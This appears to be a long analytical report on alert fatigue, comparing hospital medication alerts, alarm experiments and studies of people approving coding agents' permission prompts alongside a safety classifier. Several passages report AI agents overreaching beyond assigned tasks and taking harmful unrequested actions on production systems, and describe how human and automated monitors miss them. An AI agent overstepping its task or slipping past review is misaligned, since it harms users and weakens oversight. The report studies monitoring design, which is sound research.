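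Of the 56 students, 35 had settled on a simple rule and either answered or ignored at least 90% of alarms, although the previous result looks like matching at the lower end. In the groups where at most half the alarms were correct, 16 of the 35 students ignored nearly all of them, 16 answered some, and three answered nearly all. The students had practised with feedback and knew the alarms' true accuracy, which may be why so many found the better strategy.

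Ignoring the alarms was usually the right choice for the students. They lost the same number of points for either kind of mistake, so ignoring alarms that were correct only 10% of the time was sensible and not a sign of inattention. The same habit would be dangerous in a plant where a missed fault could kill someone.

False alarms also slow people down. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, measured how quickly people responded to warnings. According to Manzey and colleagues, people in that experiment mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were true, but slowly when only 25% were.

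### When people can check

Unlike a developer, who can open the console, the students in the chemical plant experiment couldn't check whether an alarm was true. Manzey and colleagues ran three more experiments in which students could check, and the results are a serious problem for the simplest version of this view.

In the second experiment, 80 students could look inside a container before deciding. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't work on their other task. They checked nearly every alarm even when 90% of alarms were false, and nobody in the low-accuracy groups came close to ignoring them all. Students whose alarms were 10% correct made the right decision on 98% of them. Those whose alarms were 70% correct did so on only 82%, partly because they often trusted an alarm without checking it. Checking left less time for the other task, so students in the three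 groups with the least accurate alarms completed about 61 orders, compared with about 75 when checking was impossible.

Making the check take about 14 seconds barely changed this. Giving students a third task at the same time had a larger effect. These busier students ignored most alarms when only 10% were correct, but still checked most of them when 30% were correct.

False alarms therefore seem to make people dismiss warnings mainly when both the alarms are very inaccurate and the people are busy. Many reviewers of safety flags face both conditions. In the running example, only 4.3% of flags are real, a lower rate than any these students faced, and the developer has her own work to do.

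The students also accepted a 10% risk of acting on a false alarm much more readily than a 10% risk of missing a true one, even though the points for the two mistakes were the same. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the chemical plant story may have made a miss seem worse. If so, even imaginary stakes influenced people when many weak alarms discouraged them from responding.

### Alert fatigue in hospitals

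Doctors can usually check an alert against what they know about the patient, but they are busy and override most medication alerts. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, which means dismissing alerts because there are too many or because too many are irrelevant.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two ways this might happen. Clinicians might have too much information to sort through (overload), or they might stop noticing an alert after seeing it many times (desensitisation). The researchers used three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York City. The records covered about 1.3 million reminders about care such as vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

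Clinicians who got more reminders accepted a smaller share of them. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% drop in the likelihood of accepting one. If the same pattern held for an individual clinician, one who accepted 20% of reminders at three per visit would accept 14% at four and about 10% at five. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

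These results fit overload better than desensitisation. Only one of the six newly launched reminders the researchers followed showed an early peak and then a decline. That reminder was for flu vaccinations, and patients who came in later in the season had probably already been vaccinated elsewhere. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, so a full schedule alone doesn't explain the pattern.

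Clinicians may have good reasons to ignore repeated reminders. A doctor who knows that a patient tolerates two drugs together, for example, learns nothing from a second warning about them. After a clinician overrode a reminder, later copies for the same patient were overridden 88% of the time, compared with 52% if the clinician had accepted the first.

The study has other limits. It compared clinicians with one another, and those who get more reminders tend to have sicker patients, who may need more of the visit for other things. The researchers adjusted for the number of conditions patients had, but not for everything that makes a visit complicated. Clinicians who got more drug alerts per visit were also more likely to accept reminders, the opposite of what we would expect from simple overload. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts, compared with 0.2% for doctors, so people in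 the same clinics can react differently to similar alerts. Most importantly, the records didn't include the severity of each drug interaction, so although the study supports the claim that the number of alerts matters, it can't show that the number matters more than the stakes.

Other hospital research is broadly consistent with this. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*, a review of 60 articles published up to 2021, reports that acceptance fell as clinicians got more alerts in total and more interruptions per order. Results for repeated alerts conflicted, with one study finding higher acceptance and another much lower. But acceptance also rose with the severity of the possible harm, so stakes seem to matter too.

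In a 2026 review, *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts reported mainly negative effects. Frequent false alarms led staff to ignore alarms, including ones that could have signalled a real decline, and some staff deliberately switched alarms off.

Timing and relevance may matter as much as the number of alerts. A participant in the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and getting an alert about resuscitation preferences. The subject was important, but dealing with it "right then is not a priority". Some participants said that useless alerts caused them less fatigue because they had stopped relying on the alerts.

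Alert fatigue is hard to define. A doctor who dismisses every alert without thinking may feel no fatigue. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026), Ray, Wilson and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one had a working definition of alert fatigue. That review used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue, which makes "too many alerts cause fatigue" true by definition, so no evidence could count against it.

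Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a large and lasting fall in *appropriate* responses from the same people, after allowing for other causes. Only three of the 22 reviews reported whether overrides were appropriate. They also suggest comparing override rates across kinds of alert. A tired doctor would be expected to override every kind at a similar rate, whereas a doctor who overrides one kind far more often than the others may have misjudged it, or the alert may be badly designed. Cutting alerts would help the tired doctor, but the other doctor needs a clearer explanation of the danger.

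### Anthropic's approval study

Anthropic looked for the same problem among people who approve the actions of coding agents. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

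The testers stopped the dangerous command 13.6% of the time (143 of 1,053). Anthropic's auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands (937). The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed six that they had stopped.

The testers stopped six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, about 5%, and about 15% of the ones it caught. So they didn't make up for the classifier's weaknesses. Requiring both to approve a command would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

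The result most relevant to this view is that testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Tiredness could explain the decline, but so could learning, since a tester who has seen 50 harmless prompts has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. A break would reduce tiredness but wouldn't undo the learning. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from the start, perhaps by clicking faster, unless the timing of the dangerous command was random.

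This looks like the desensitisation that Ancker and colleagues did not find, but the two studies are hard to compare because they measured it over very different periods. The clinicians had already received thousands of alerts a year before the new reminders were introduced, so most of any decline in their general attention could have happened by then.

Anthropic's usage data suggest that people also approve prompts out of habit outside the laboratory. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in its earlier account of auto mode. But they reject 39% of plans when the agent presents a whole plan for approval.

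The 97% approval rate is compatible with careful review. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer who stopped only harmful actions would approve 99.9% of prompts. The plan results also don't show that users would catch 39% of dangers if they saw fewer prompts, since people often reject a plan just because they want something done differently. But the contrast does show that the same group of users is willing to say no when they get something readable at a point where their answer shapes the work.

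Many users stop reviewing altogether. Anthropic reports that 62% have either used the setting that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of mishaps with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval played a part in 80 cases and prompts that didn't explain a command's effect in 31. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine and doesn't reveal what the script will delete. These reports can't show how often such mishaps happen, but they show that a reviewer who faces hundreds of prompts can respond by no longer reviewing them, much as the hospital staff switched off their alarms.

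### What the approval study leaves open

No tester had a warning to override, so the study can't show how people respond to a monitor's flags. People might stop the same command far more often if it came with a red label and a reason, at least until they had seen many red labels on harmless commands.

The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. A developer whose company's bookings are stored on the volume would have a better reason to read the command. Anthropic didn't vary the stakes, so the study doesn't show how much having something to lose would help. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which makes sense only if reviewers are much more careful there than these testers were.

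The comparison between testers and classifier also counts only dangerous commands, so a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. It leaves out how many harmless commands each stopped, which is needed to judge the classifier fairly. The 0.4% rate of false flags mentioned earlier comes from an older version of the classifier, tested on different commands. Anthropic also sells the product and published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in a result that favoured the classifier.

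Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, rating how serious the harm was and whether the user had asked for it. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent took a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, at the level of damage to a production system. But users weren't assigned to a mode at random. People who chose auto mode may have been more experienced or may have given the agent safer work. The sample also contains only flagged sessions, so if the safety system flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode than with manual approval, auto mode would look safer than it is.

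The 13.6% result is still poor, because the commands were clearly dangerous and the testers were professionals. The study is strong evidence that approving a long series of ordinary prompts provides little protection, but much weaker evidence about reviewers who see only flags.

### Developers with more at stake

Higher stakes do not seem to make developers careful enough to counter the effect of too many approval prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. The 65 who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported doing so more often than the others for six of the seven types.

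Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved actions without a close look.

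Developers on critical systems may face more requests because their employers require more approvals, and so pay less attention to each one. That explanation would fit this view, but nobody has tested it. These developers might also use agents more heavily, or be more honest about their habits.

The survey also contains some evidence that people adjust to the stakes of individual actions. Only 21% often approved requests to read passwords and other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for requests to use the internet or connected tools. Practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues likewise said they looked harder at riskier requests. A developer could well review risky requests more closely than safe ones, yet review both less closely than a colleague who gets fewer requests. Both stakes and volume would then matter, but a comparison between developers would mostly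 show the effect of volume.

### Whether fewer flags help

If weak flags are the main problem, removing them should make reviewers act on more of the ones that remain. Companies that build agents already reason similarly. According to the Singapore Consensus, Perplexity and Anthropic both named approval fatigue as a core weakness in their responses to a US government consultation, and Microsoft argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. Under Microsoft's proposal, stakes would help decide which cases reviewers see, whether or not stakes also affect how reviewers judge them.

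Hospitals have tried removing alerts, with very uneven results. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before a hospital retired irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* includes two more cases. One hospital system suppressed interaction alerts of intermediate severity, which cut the number of alerts in the study from 19,217 to 4,461, but acceptance rose only from 2.1% to 3.9%. Another changed its alerts about drugs that raise potassium to account for the patient's recent blood tests. The number of these alerts fell from 1,461 to 89, and acceptance rose from 24% to 88%.

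The difference suggests that the accuracy of alerts matters more than their number. The potassium alerts became rarer because the system stopped warning about patients who weren't at risk, so the remaining alerts were more likely to be about patients who were. Removing a whole category of alerts also reduces the total, but it doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

Even the potassium result doesn't prove that doctors became more attentive. If a hospital removes only the alerts that doctors would have overridden anyway, the acceptance rate rises without any doctor changing her behaviour. The figures imply that doctors accepted about 356 alerts before the change and 78 after it. A better test would follow the same serious alerts throughout and measure whether doctors acted on more of them after the others were removed.

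The two stages of Anthropic's classifier show how large the gain could be. Suppose again that agents take 100,000 actions in a month, of which 100 are harmful. The fast filter alone would send reviewers about 8,600 flags, including 93 of the harmful actions. Adding the slower second stage would cut this to about 480 flags, including 83 of the harmful actions. It would remove about 8,100 false flags and lose ten correct ones.

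With the shorter list, reviewers stop more real dangers in total as long as they are at least an eighth more likely to stop each one. Anthropic's testers were more than three times as likely to stop a dangerous command early in a session as after 50 prompts. If reviewers stopped 5% of the dangers in the long list and 17% of those in the short one, they would stop about 5 with the long list and 14 with the short one. These rates come from prompts without warnings, so the totals are only illustrative, but a much smaller improvement could still justify the shorter list.

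Yet people can approve bad actions even when they see very few requests. In Yan's experiment, people supervised 18 agent actions, seven of which overreached by going beyond the assigned task. One group decided whether to approve each action. For a second group, a model automatically allowed eight actions and passed on the other ten, including all seven that overreached, so 70% of the requests this group saw involved real overreach. A third group wrote standing rules in advance. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary of the results, those rules blocked less overreach than either of the other designs, and people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when asked about them.

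Eighteen requests are too few to cause fatigue, and seven in 18 is a far higher predictive value than most monitors achieve. The participants may not have recognised the overreach, or they may not have minded it. Yan scored actions by whether the task required them and noted that this can conflict with what a user wants. A user who asks an agent to book a meeting room may be pleased when it also orders lunch, and she would approve that request however many others she had already reviewed that day.

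## Why the experiments on stakes disagree

People can approve bad actions even when they see few requests, so the number of requests can't be the only cause. The size of the possible loss may also matter, but experiments disagree about its effect. Auditors who expected a lawsuit moved closer to a decision aid's figure. But German students who imagined that a wrong decision could end a company relied less on a program, even though it was right more often than a human consultant.

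The experiments disagree partly because of what they count. Suppose an AI adviser is right in 28 of 40 yes-or-no cases. Someone who follows the advice in those 28 cases and rejects it in the other 12 gets everything right. Someone who follows it in 28 cases picked at random gets only about 23 right. Both follow the AI equally often, so they get the same result in an experiment that counts only how often people follow advice.

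Few experiments measure whether people both accept correct AI advice and reject wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched for such studies since 2018. Only 22 of their 729 search results qualified, and 20 of those studied novices.

### Whether a tournament explains Ashton's result

According to *The Effect of Time Pressure, Task Complexity and Litigation Risk*, which reports the lawsuit experiment, Ashton's prize reduced reliance because the auditors were competing for it and because their aid was right only half the time. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but other results allow a rough test.

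Ashton's scores suggest that departing from the aid could raise an auditor's chance of finishing in the top two of 51 from 4% to about 7%. This estimate assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that the other auditors behave like those who had the aid but no prize (an average of 6.38 and a variance of 1.85), so a top-two finish takes a score of about 8.8. For the auditor who departs from the aid, it uses the average and variance that Ashton found with the prize (6.04 and 3.35).

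However, feedback and the requirement to justify ratings also reduced reliance on the aid, and neither of those is a contest. (The lawsuit paper also cites the experiment by Arkes and colleagues as evidence that higher stakes increase reliance, although paying those students made them rely on the formula less.)

The aid's accuracy is an even weaker explanation. Ashton's auditors chose among four ratings, so an aid that was right half the time was about twice as accurate as guessing. The auditors may still have thought 50% was poor, which could explain why they relied on the aid too little in general. But the aid was equally accurate with and without the prize, so its accuracy explains the drop only if pressure drives people away from aids they consider weak and toward aids they consider strong. That is possible, but nobody has shown it. The switch would have to happen somewhere between 70%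 and 80% accuracy, because the German students moved away from an algorithm that was right 70% of the time and the aid in the lawsuit experiment was right 80% of the time.

The two experiments also differ in a way the paper doesn't discuss. Ashton's prize was real, while the lawsuit was imaginary, and the auditors who read about it earned a fixed $50 for charity however well they did. A real prize gives people a reason to work harder and add their own judgment, but an imaginary lawsuit mostly gives them a reason to think about which figure would look best in court.

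### People who get bad advice

Two recent studies used real money and had opposite results. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose details that their AI model almost always got wrong. In three of their five experiments, with 2,508 people in total, some participants won ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. They could also decline to answer at no cost.

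In the two experiments where people chose whether to ask the AI, the money made them ask less often. Over six questions, they asked 4.93 times on average instead of 5.44 in one experiment, and 4.53 instead of 5.27 in the other. Accuracy rose from 10% to 17% in one and from 11% to 16% in the other. In the third experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and accuracy rose from 7% to 14%.

In these experiments, people followed the AI's advice less when the stakes were higher, and they were right to do so. But nearly all the advice was wrong, so anyone who became more suspicious of the AI in general would have done better. The experiments therefore can't show whether people got better at telling good advice from bad.

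The money also had less effect than it should have. Answering pays only if the chance of being right is better than even. In the first of these experiments, people with access to the AI lost more than six cents per question on average, yet they declined only 2% of the questions. Their average confidence was about 74 out of 100, so they probably thought answering was a good bet, and raising the stakes doesn't help much when people are badly wrong about the odds.

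In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) found that people followed wrong advice more when the stakes were higher. He had 52 people diagnose a bone disease in imaginary creatures made of blocks, first alone and then with an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. The low-stakes group could earn a £1.50 bonus and read that the disease was mild. The high-stakes group could earn £4.50 and read that it was life-threatening.

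The high-stakes group took longer over the AI-supported diagnoses but was no more accurate. When participants had been right on their own and the AI was wrong, the median participant in the low-stakes group kept the right answer 42% of the time, compared with 33% in the high-stakes group (p = 0.054). Across all cases where the AI was wrong, the high-stakes group gave significantly more wrong answers, the opposite of what Johnson had predicted.

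The bonus rules make this more surprising. The larger bonus shrank if accuracy fell below 90% and disappeared at 75%, while the smaller one shrank below 75% and disappeared at 60%. Someone who always followed the AI would have been right 70% of the time and earned about £1 of the smaller bonus but none of the larger one. The high-stakes group therefore had more reason to resist the AI, and practice cases that came with the right answers had shown them that it made mistakes. But the experiment raised the accuracy target along with the money, and a target that feels out of reach may make people rely more on whatever help they have. The median rating for the importance of the diagnosis was also 5 out of 5 in both groups, so the high-stakes group may not have felt that more was at stake.

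A very grave scenario doesn't stop people from deferring to a machine either. In Holbrook, Holman and colleagues' *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), people played drone operators after being reminded that mistakes could kill children. They saw eight images flash past, each marked as enemy or civilian, and then had to recall how one was marked. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answers at random, and they could change their minds before deciding whether to fire a missile.

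| | First experiment (135 people) | Second experiment (423 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants didn't know that the advice was random. Their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55%, so switching was reasonable for anyone who thought the robot was more accurate than that. Their mistake was believing this without evidence. Because no group did the task with a harmless story, the experiments can't show whether the stakes made people more or less deferential.

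Participants' choices depended partly on which mistake was worse. They were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so they resisted the robot more when its advice favored killing someone.

### Risk and the decision to check

When people can check what a machine tells them, higher stakes seem to make them check more. One experiment tested this in virtual reality, using the fear of falling. Its 65 participants had to cross a ramp that could collapse if they had misjudged the atmosphere and chosen the wrong protective coating. The ramp was either half a metre or 70 metres above the ground. An automated system gave 34 of the participants a complete diagnosis, which they could check against instrument readings.

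These 34 people checked more readings at 70 metres and took 42.6 seconds per trial on average, compared with 38.7 at the lower height. They checked less as the session went on, but this decline was much weaker at 70 metres. They reported about the same trust in the system at both heights, so asking them about trust wouldn't have revealed the difference. However, the researchers had told everyone to verify the diagnosis and excluded three people who never did. The system was also never wrong, so the experiment can't show whether the extra checks would have led anyone to override a bad diagnosis.

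Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, varied both the seriousness of the task and the accuracy of the alarms. An automated system helped 72 students look for the digit 3 in a blurry picture that vanished after a second. Students gained ten points for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one, and lost two for taking a second look. Half were told they were screening for cancer and half that they were sorting harmless tissue, but the points were the same for both groups.

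Students whose system gave many false alarms (only 60% of its alarms were correct) took second looks more often than anyone else in the cancer version and less often than anyone else in the tissue version. The story made little difference for students using the other two systems, whose alarms were correct 80% of the time.

Accepting an alarm that is right 60% of the time earns two points on average, while a perfect second look would earn eight. For an alarm that is right 80% of the time, the figures are six and eight. Students therefore had the most to gain from checking the weak alarms in both versions, but the serious story seems to have been what made them do it. This is awkward for the view that weak alarms make stakes irrelevant. (It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the cancer version also used red and green signals where the tissue version used two shades of blue. And 60% is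 far better than the 4.3% in the running example.)

Risk may also change why people ignore alarms. Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, had 88 people fly a simulated aircraft with an alarm system that was 90% or 60% reliable. People in the high-risk group believed they would have to stay longer without extra pay if they did badly. False alarms affected how people responded to alarms. In the high-risk group, they seemed to do so partly by lowering trust, but the low-risk group showed no such link. According to Chancey's dissertation on the experiment, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), reliability affected responses to alarms only when the system's errors were mostly false alarms.

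This doesn't show that risk made people respond more or less often. Zhao, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2019), in *Error Type, Risk, Performance, and Trust*, even say the experiment found no significant role for risk. Both accounts could be right, because a link can be significant in one group and not in the other even when the difference between the groups isn't significant.

### The designs side by side

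| Experiment | What rose | How often the aid was right | Alternative to the aid | Who would be blamed | What the score counted | Effect of higher stakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filiz and colleagues (2023, 2026) | Seriousness of a story | 70% | Another person, right 60% of the time | Nobody | Following | Less following |
| Bizer and colleagues | Losing money instead of missing a gain | 70% | Another person, right 60% of the time | Nobody | Following | Less following |
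| Saragih and Morrison | Seriousness of a story | As often as an expert, or more | Another person | Nobody | Willingness to follow | More following |
| Arkes and colleagues | Pay per right answer | 70% | Oneself | Nobody | Following and accuracy | Less following, wrongly |
| Ashton | Prize for the top two | 50%, with four options | Oneself | Nobody | Following and accuracy | Less following, wrongly |
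| Lawsuit experiment | Legal risk | 80% | Oneself | The auditor | Following | More following |
| Haduong and Smith | Penalty for wrong answers | About 50% | Oneself | Nobody | Rightly following | Little change, or slightly worse |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Pay and penalty | Almost never | Oneself, or no answer | Nobody | Requests for advice and accuracy | Less following, rightly |
| Johnson | Bonus, target and story | 70% | Oneself | Nobody | Rightly following | More following of wrong advice |
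| Virtual-reality ramp | Height of a fall | Always | Instrument readings | Nobody | Checking | More checking |
| Wiczorek and Meyer | Seriousness of a story | 60% or 80% of alarms | A second look | Nobody | Checking | More checking, mainly of the weaker system |

No single feature separates the experiments where people followed automated advice more as stakes rose from those where they followed it less. With aids that were right 70% of the time, people followed the advice less at higher stakes in several experiments, but followed wrong advice more in Johnson's. When the alternative was another person, the German students chose the algorithm less often as stakes rose, while the people Saragih and Morrison surveyed became more willing to use one.

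Blame is a promising explanation for the lawsuit result, but the lawsuit experiment is the only one in the table where the stakes included blame for the participant. Ashton also made participants accountable, by requiring them to justify their ratings, and this reduced reliance. The results may differ because a court and a researcher who reads written reasons want different things, but this is a guess.

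The most consistent result is that people put in more effort when the stakes rose, as they did in all four experiments that measured time or checking. Whether the effort made them more accurate seems to depend on whether checking could reveal the answer. A second look at the picture or the instruments could settle the question, but looking longer at a fake hotel review or an unfamiliar creature often couldn't, and those participants became no more accurate. This pattern favours the view that stakes make people check more carefully, provided that checking is possible. But it is easy to find a pattern in eleven results after seeing them all, so this one needs to be tested on new data.

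### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could recruit developers who already supervise coding agents and give each of them 100 flagged commands. The researchers would write the commands, so they would know which were dangerous. The developer could uphold or override each flag, either immediately or after spending a minute checking a simulated cloud console.

Mistakes would reduce a donation to a charity the developer had chosen. The loss would be real but wouldn't punish the developer, which would keep stakes separate from accountability. To keep this affordable, the researchers could draw one flag per developer at the end and, if the developer had misjudged it, deduct a thousandth of the stated loss from a $60 donation.

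Four things would vary independently:

- A missed danger costs $5,000 or $50,000.
- A needless stop costs $500 or $5,000.
- Of the flags, 5% or 30% are real.
- The developer has to explain missed dangers to a senior engineer while the monitor's makers answer for needless stops, or the other way round.

That makes 16 combinations, and the task has to stay the same in all of them. Zhao and colleagues planned to create high risk in a driving simulator by replacing straight roads with curvy ones, which would also have made the driving harder. In this experiment, every developer would see the same five dangerous commands and 70 harmless ones, and the researchers would compare decisions on those 75.

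The table covers the 16 combinations in eight rows because three of the four views predict that it makes no difference which mistake the developer has to explain.

| Flags that are real | Cost of a needless stop | Loss from a missed danger | If stakes turn people away: overrides | If stakes make people check: value of a perfect check | If weak flags matter most: overrides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
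| 5% | $500 | $5,000 | Fewest | $250 | Many |
| 5% | $500 | $50,000 | More | $475 | Many |
| 5% | $5,000 | $5,000 | More | $250 | Many |
| 5% | $5,000 | $50,000 | Most | $2,500 | Many |
| 30% | $500 | $5,000 | Fewest | $350 | Few |
| 30% | $500 | $50,000 | More | $350 | Few |
| 30% | $5,000 | $5,000 | More | $1,500 | Few |
| 30% | $5,000 | $50,000 | Most | $3,500 | Few |

If people choose what they can best defend, then in every row, developers who have to explain missed dangers override few flags and those who have to explain needless stops override many, whatever the losses are.

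If higher stakes make people check, they should check most when a check can save the most. Raising only the loss from a needless stop doesn't increase that saving when 5% of flags are real, and raising only the loss from a missed danger doesn't increase it when 30% are real. Developers who still check more in these cases are responding to large numbers in general, not to what a check could save.

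The researchers would also have to measure overrides of real and false flags separately. If developers rely less on the monitor, they override more of both kinds. If they check flags more carefully, they override fewer real flags and more false ones. If a larger possible loss just makes them cautious, they override fewer of both.

The main obstacle is recruiting enough professionals. A developer in the 5% condition sees only five real dangers. The researchers would need about 290 such decisions on each side of the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share overridden from 30% to 20%. That means at least 58 developers per side, and more in practice because one person's decisions tend to be similar. The whole design would probably take several hundred developers. With a smaller budget, the researchers would do best to keep only the 5% condition and vary just the loss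 from a missed danger and which mistake the developer has to explain. Almost none of the existing experiments separate those two factors, and most real monitors are probably closer to the 5% condition than to the 30% one.

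## Whether overrides at high stakes are usually right

No experiment has yet tested whether human reviewers are usually right to override safety monitors when stakes are high, so the best evidence comes from workplaces that keep records of overrides. Hospitals, courts and child-protection offices have years of cases in which someone went against a computer's advice, and researchers have reviewed these cases to judge whether that person was right.

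### Two wards with the same override rate

A 90% override rate can include no wrong overrides or hundreds of them, depending on how many alerts point to a real danger. Suppose two hospital wards each get 1,000 medication alerts a month, and doctors on each ward override 900. On the surgical ward, 50 alerts point to a real danger, and all 50 could be among the 100 that the doctors uphold. On the kidney ward, 400 alerts point to a real danger, so at least 300 of the overrides must be wrong, because the doctors uphold only 100 alerts.

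Measuring the share of overrides that were right is better, but it can also mislead. If the surgeons chose which 100 alerts to uphold at random, about 855 of their 900 overrides (95%) would still be right, because nearly all the alerts are false. Suppose they have some skill, and the 100 alerts they uphold include 30 of the 50 real ones. Then 880 of their 900 overrides (98%) are right. The share of right overrides has barely risen, but their catch rate, the share of real dangers they stop, has risen from 10% to 60%.

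To find out whether reviewers add knowledge, researchers have to examine both the flags that reviewers upheld and those they overrode. Hospital studies mostly examine only the overrides.

### What experts find in the charts

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Li, 2020) reviewed 23 hospital studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Experts, usually pharmacists or doctors, reread the patients' charts and judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides justified. An override could be justified, for example, if the patient had already taken the drug without trouble.

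The results depended heavily on what the alert was about. Experts justified 83% to 100% of overrides of drug-allergy alerts, 44% to 89% for doses, and 12% to 88% for drugs that weak kidneys clear slowly. For interactions between drugs, the range was 0% to 84%. (These figures come from the review's table of individual studies. Its abstract puts the top of the range for interactions at 95%, which no study in the table reports.)

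These ranges leave out an extreme case. In a study led by Karen Nanji at a 793-bed hospital, experts judged about 60% of all overrides justified, but only 2.2% of those that concerned kidney function, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

The 0% for interactions shows how much depends on the experts' standard. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) looked at intensive-care overrides where the clinician had picked "Inaccurate warning" from a menu of reasons. Experts agreed with 40 of 48 such overrides of allergy alerts but with none of 15 for interaction alerts. They counted an override as unjustified if the drug combination put the patient at risk, however rare the harm. Hardly any interaction alert is inaccurate by that standard, although a doctor closely watching the patient's heart rhythm might reasonably accept a small risk.

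*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* gives a more typical figure from a larger sample of 24,849 interaction alerts in primary care. Experts re-reviewed 496 of the overrides and judged 68.2% of them justified.

One of the intensive-care studies that Li reviewed also checked whether patients came to harm after an override. The people who looked for harm didn't know whether the experts had called the override justified.

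| What the alert was about | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged justified | Harms per 100 justified overrides | Harms per 100 unjustified overrides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug allergy | 83.6% | 83.4% | 0.6 | 11.5 |
| Drug interaction | 91.9% | 82.0% | 2.0 | 11.4 |
| Dose | 96.8% | 43.9% | 11.1 | 17.6 |
| Drugs unsuitable for older patients | 2.3% | 14.3% | 0 | 11.1 |
| Kidney function | 97.1% | 87.5% | 0 | 30.8 |

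Harm followed 16.5 of every 100 unjustified overrides and 2.7 of every 100 justified ones. These counts include harms that the drug only possibly caused, but the gap still suggests that the experts' verdicts reflect real danger and not just hospital rules. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) describes a similar pattern in an earlier study of more than 47,000 intensive-care overrides. The vast majority were appropriate, and harm, which occurred seven times in the study's sample, was more likely after inappropriate overrides.

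The table also suggests that clinicians can tell useful kinds of alert from useless ones. They accepted nearly every alert about drugs unsuitable for older patients, and the few overrides were mostly mistakes. They overrode nearly every kidney alert, and experts usually agreed with them. Dose alerts are the exception, since clinicians overrode almost all of them and experts supported fewer than half of those overrides. (The rows for doses and older patients rest on only 41 and 21 re-reviewed overrides.)

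Doctors would find it hard to learn from experience which of their overrides are unjustified. About five out of six unjustified overrides did no detectable harm, so a doctor who judges her overrides by what happens to her patients will usually conclude that she was right.

### When the alert is about something severe

Few hospital studies separate severe alerts from mild ones. In one study in Li's table, doctors overrode 96% of alerts about major interactions and 95.6% of all interaction alerts, so severity seems not to have affected how often they overrode them. Experts judged 84.5% of that hospital's overrides justified, but this figure combines every kind of alert.

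Allergy alerts allow a better comparison. Li's table includes one study of drug-allergy alerts in general and another of alerts about anaphylaxis, a reaction that can kill within minutes. Both studies cover 2009 to 2011.

| | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged justified | Unjustified overrides per 100 alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inpatients, all drug allergies | 83% | 96.5% | 2.9 |
| Inpatients, anaphylaxis | 46% | 83.9% | 7.4 |
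| Outpatients, all drug allergies | 81% | 94% | 4.9 |
| Outpatients, anaphylaxis | 68.8% | 100% | 0 |

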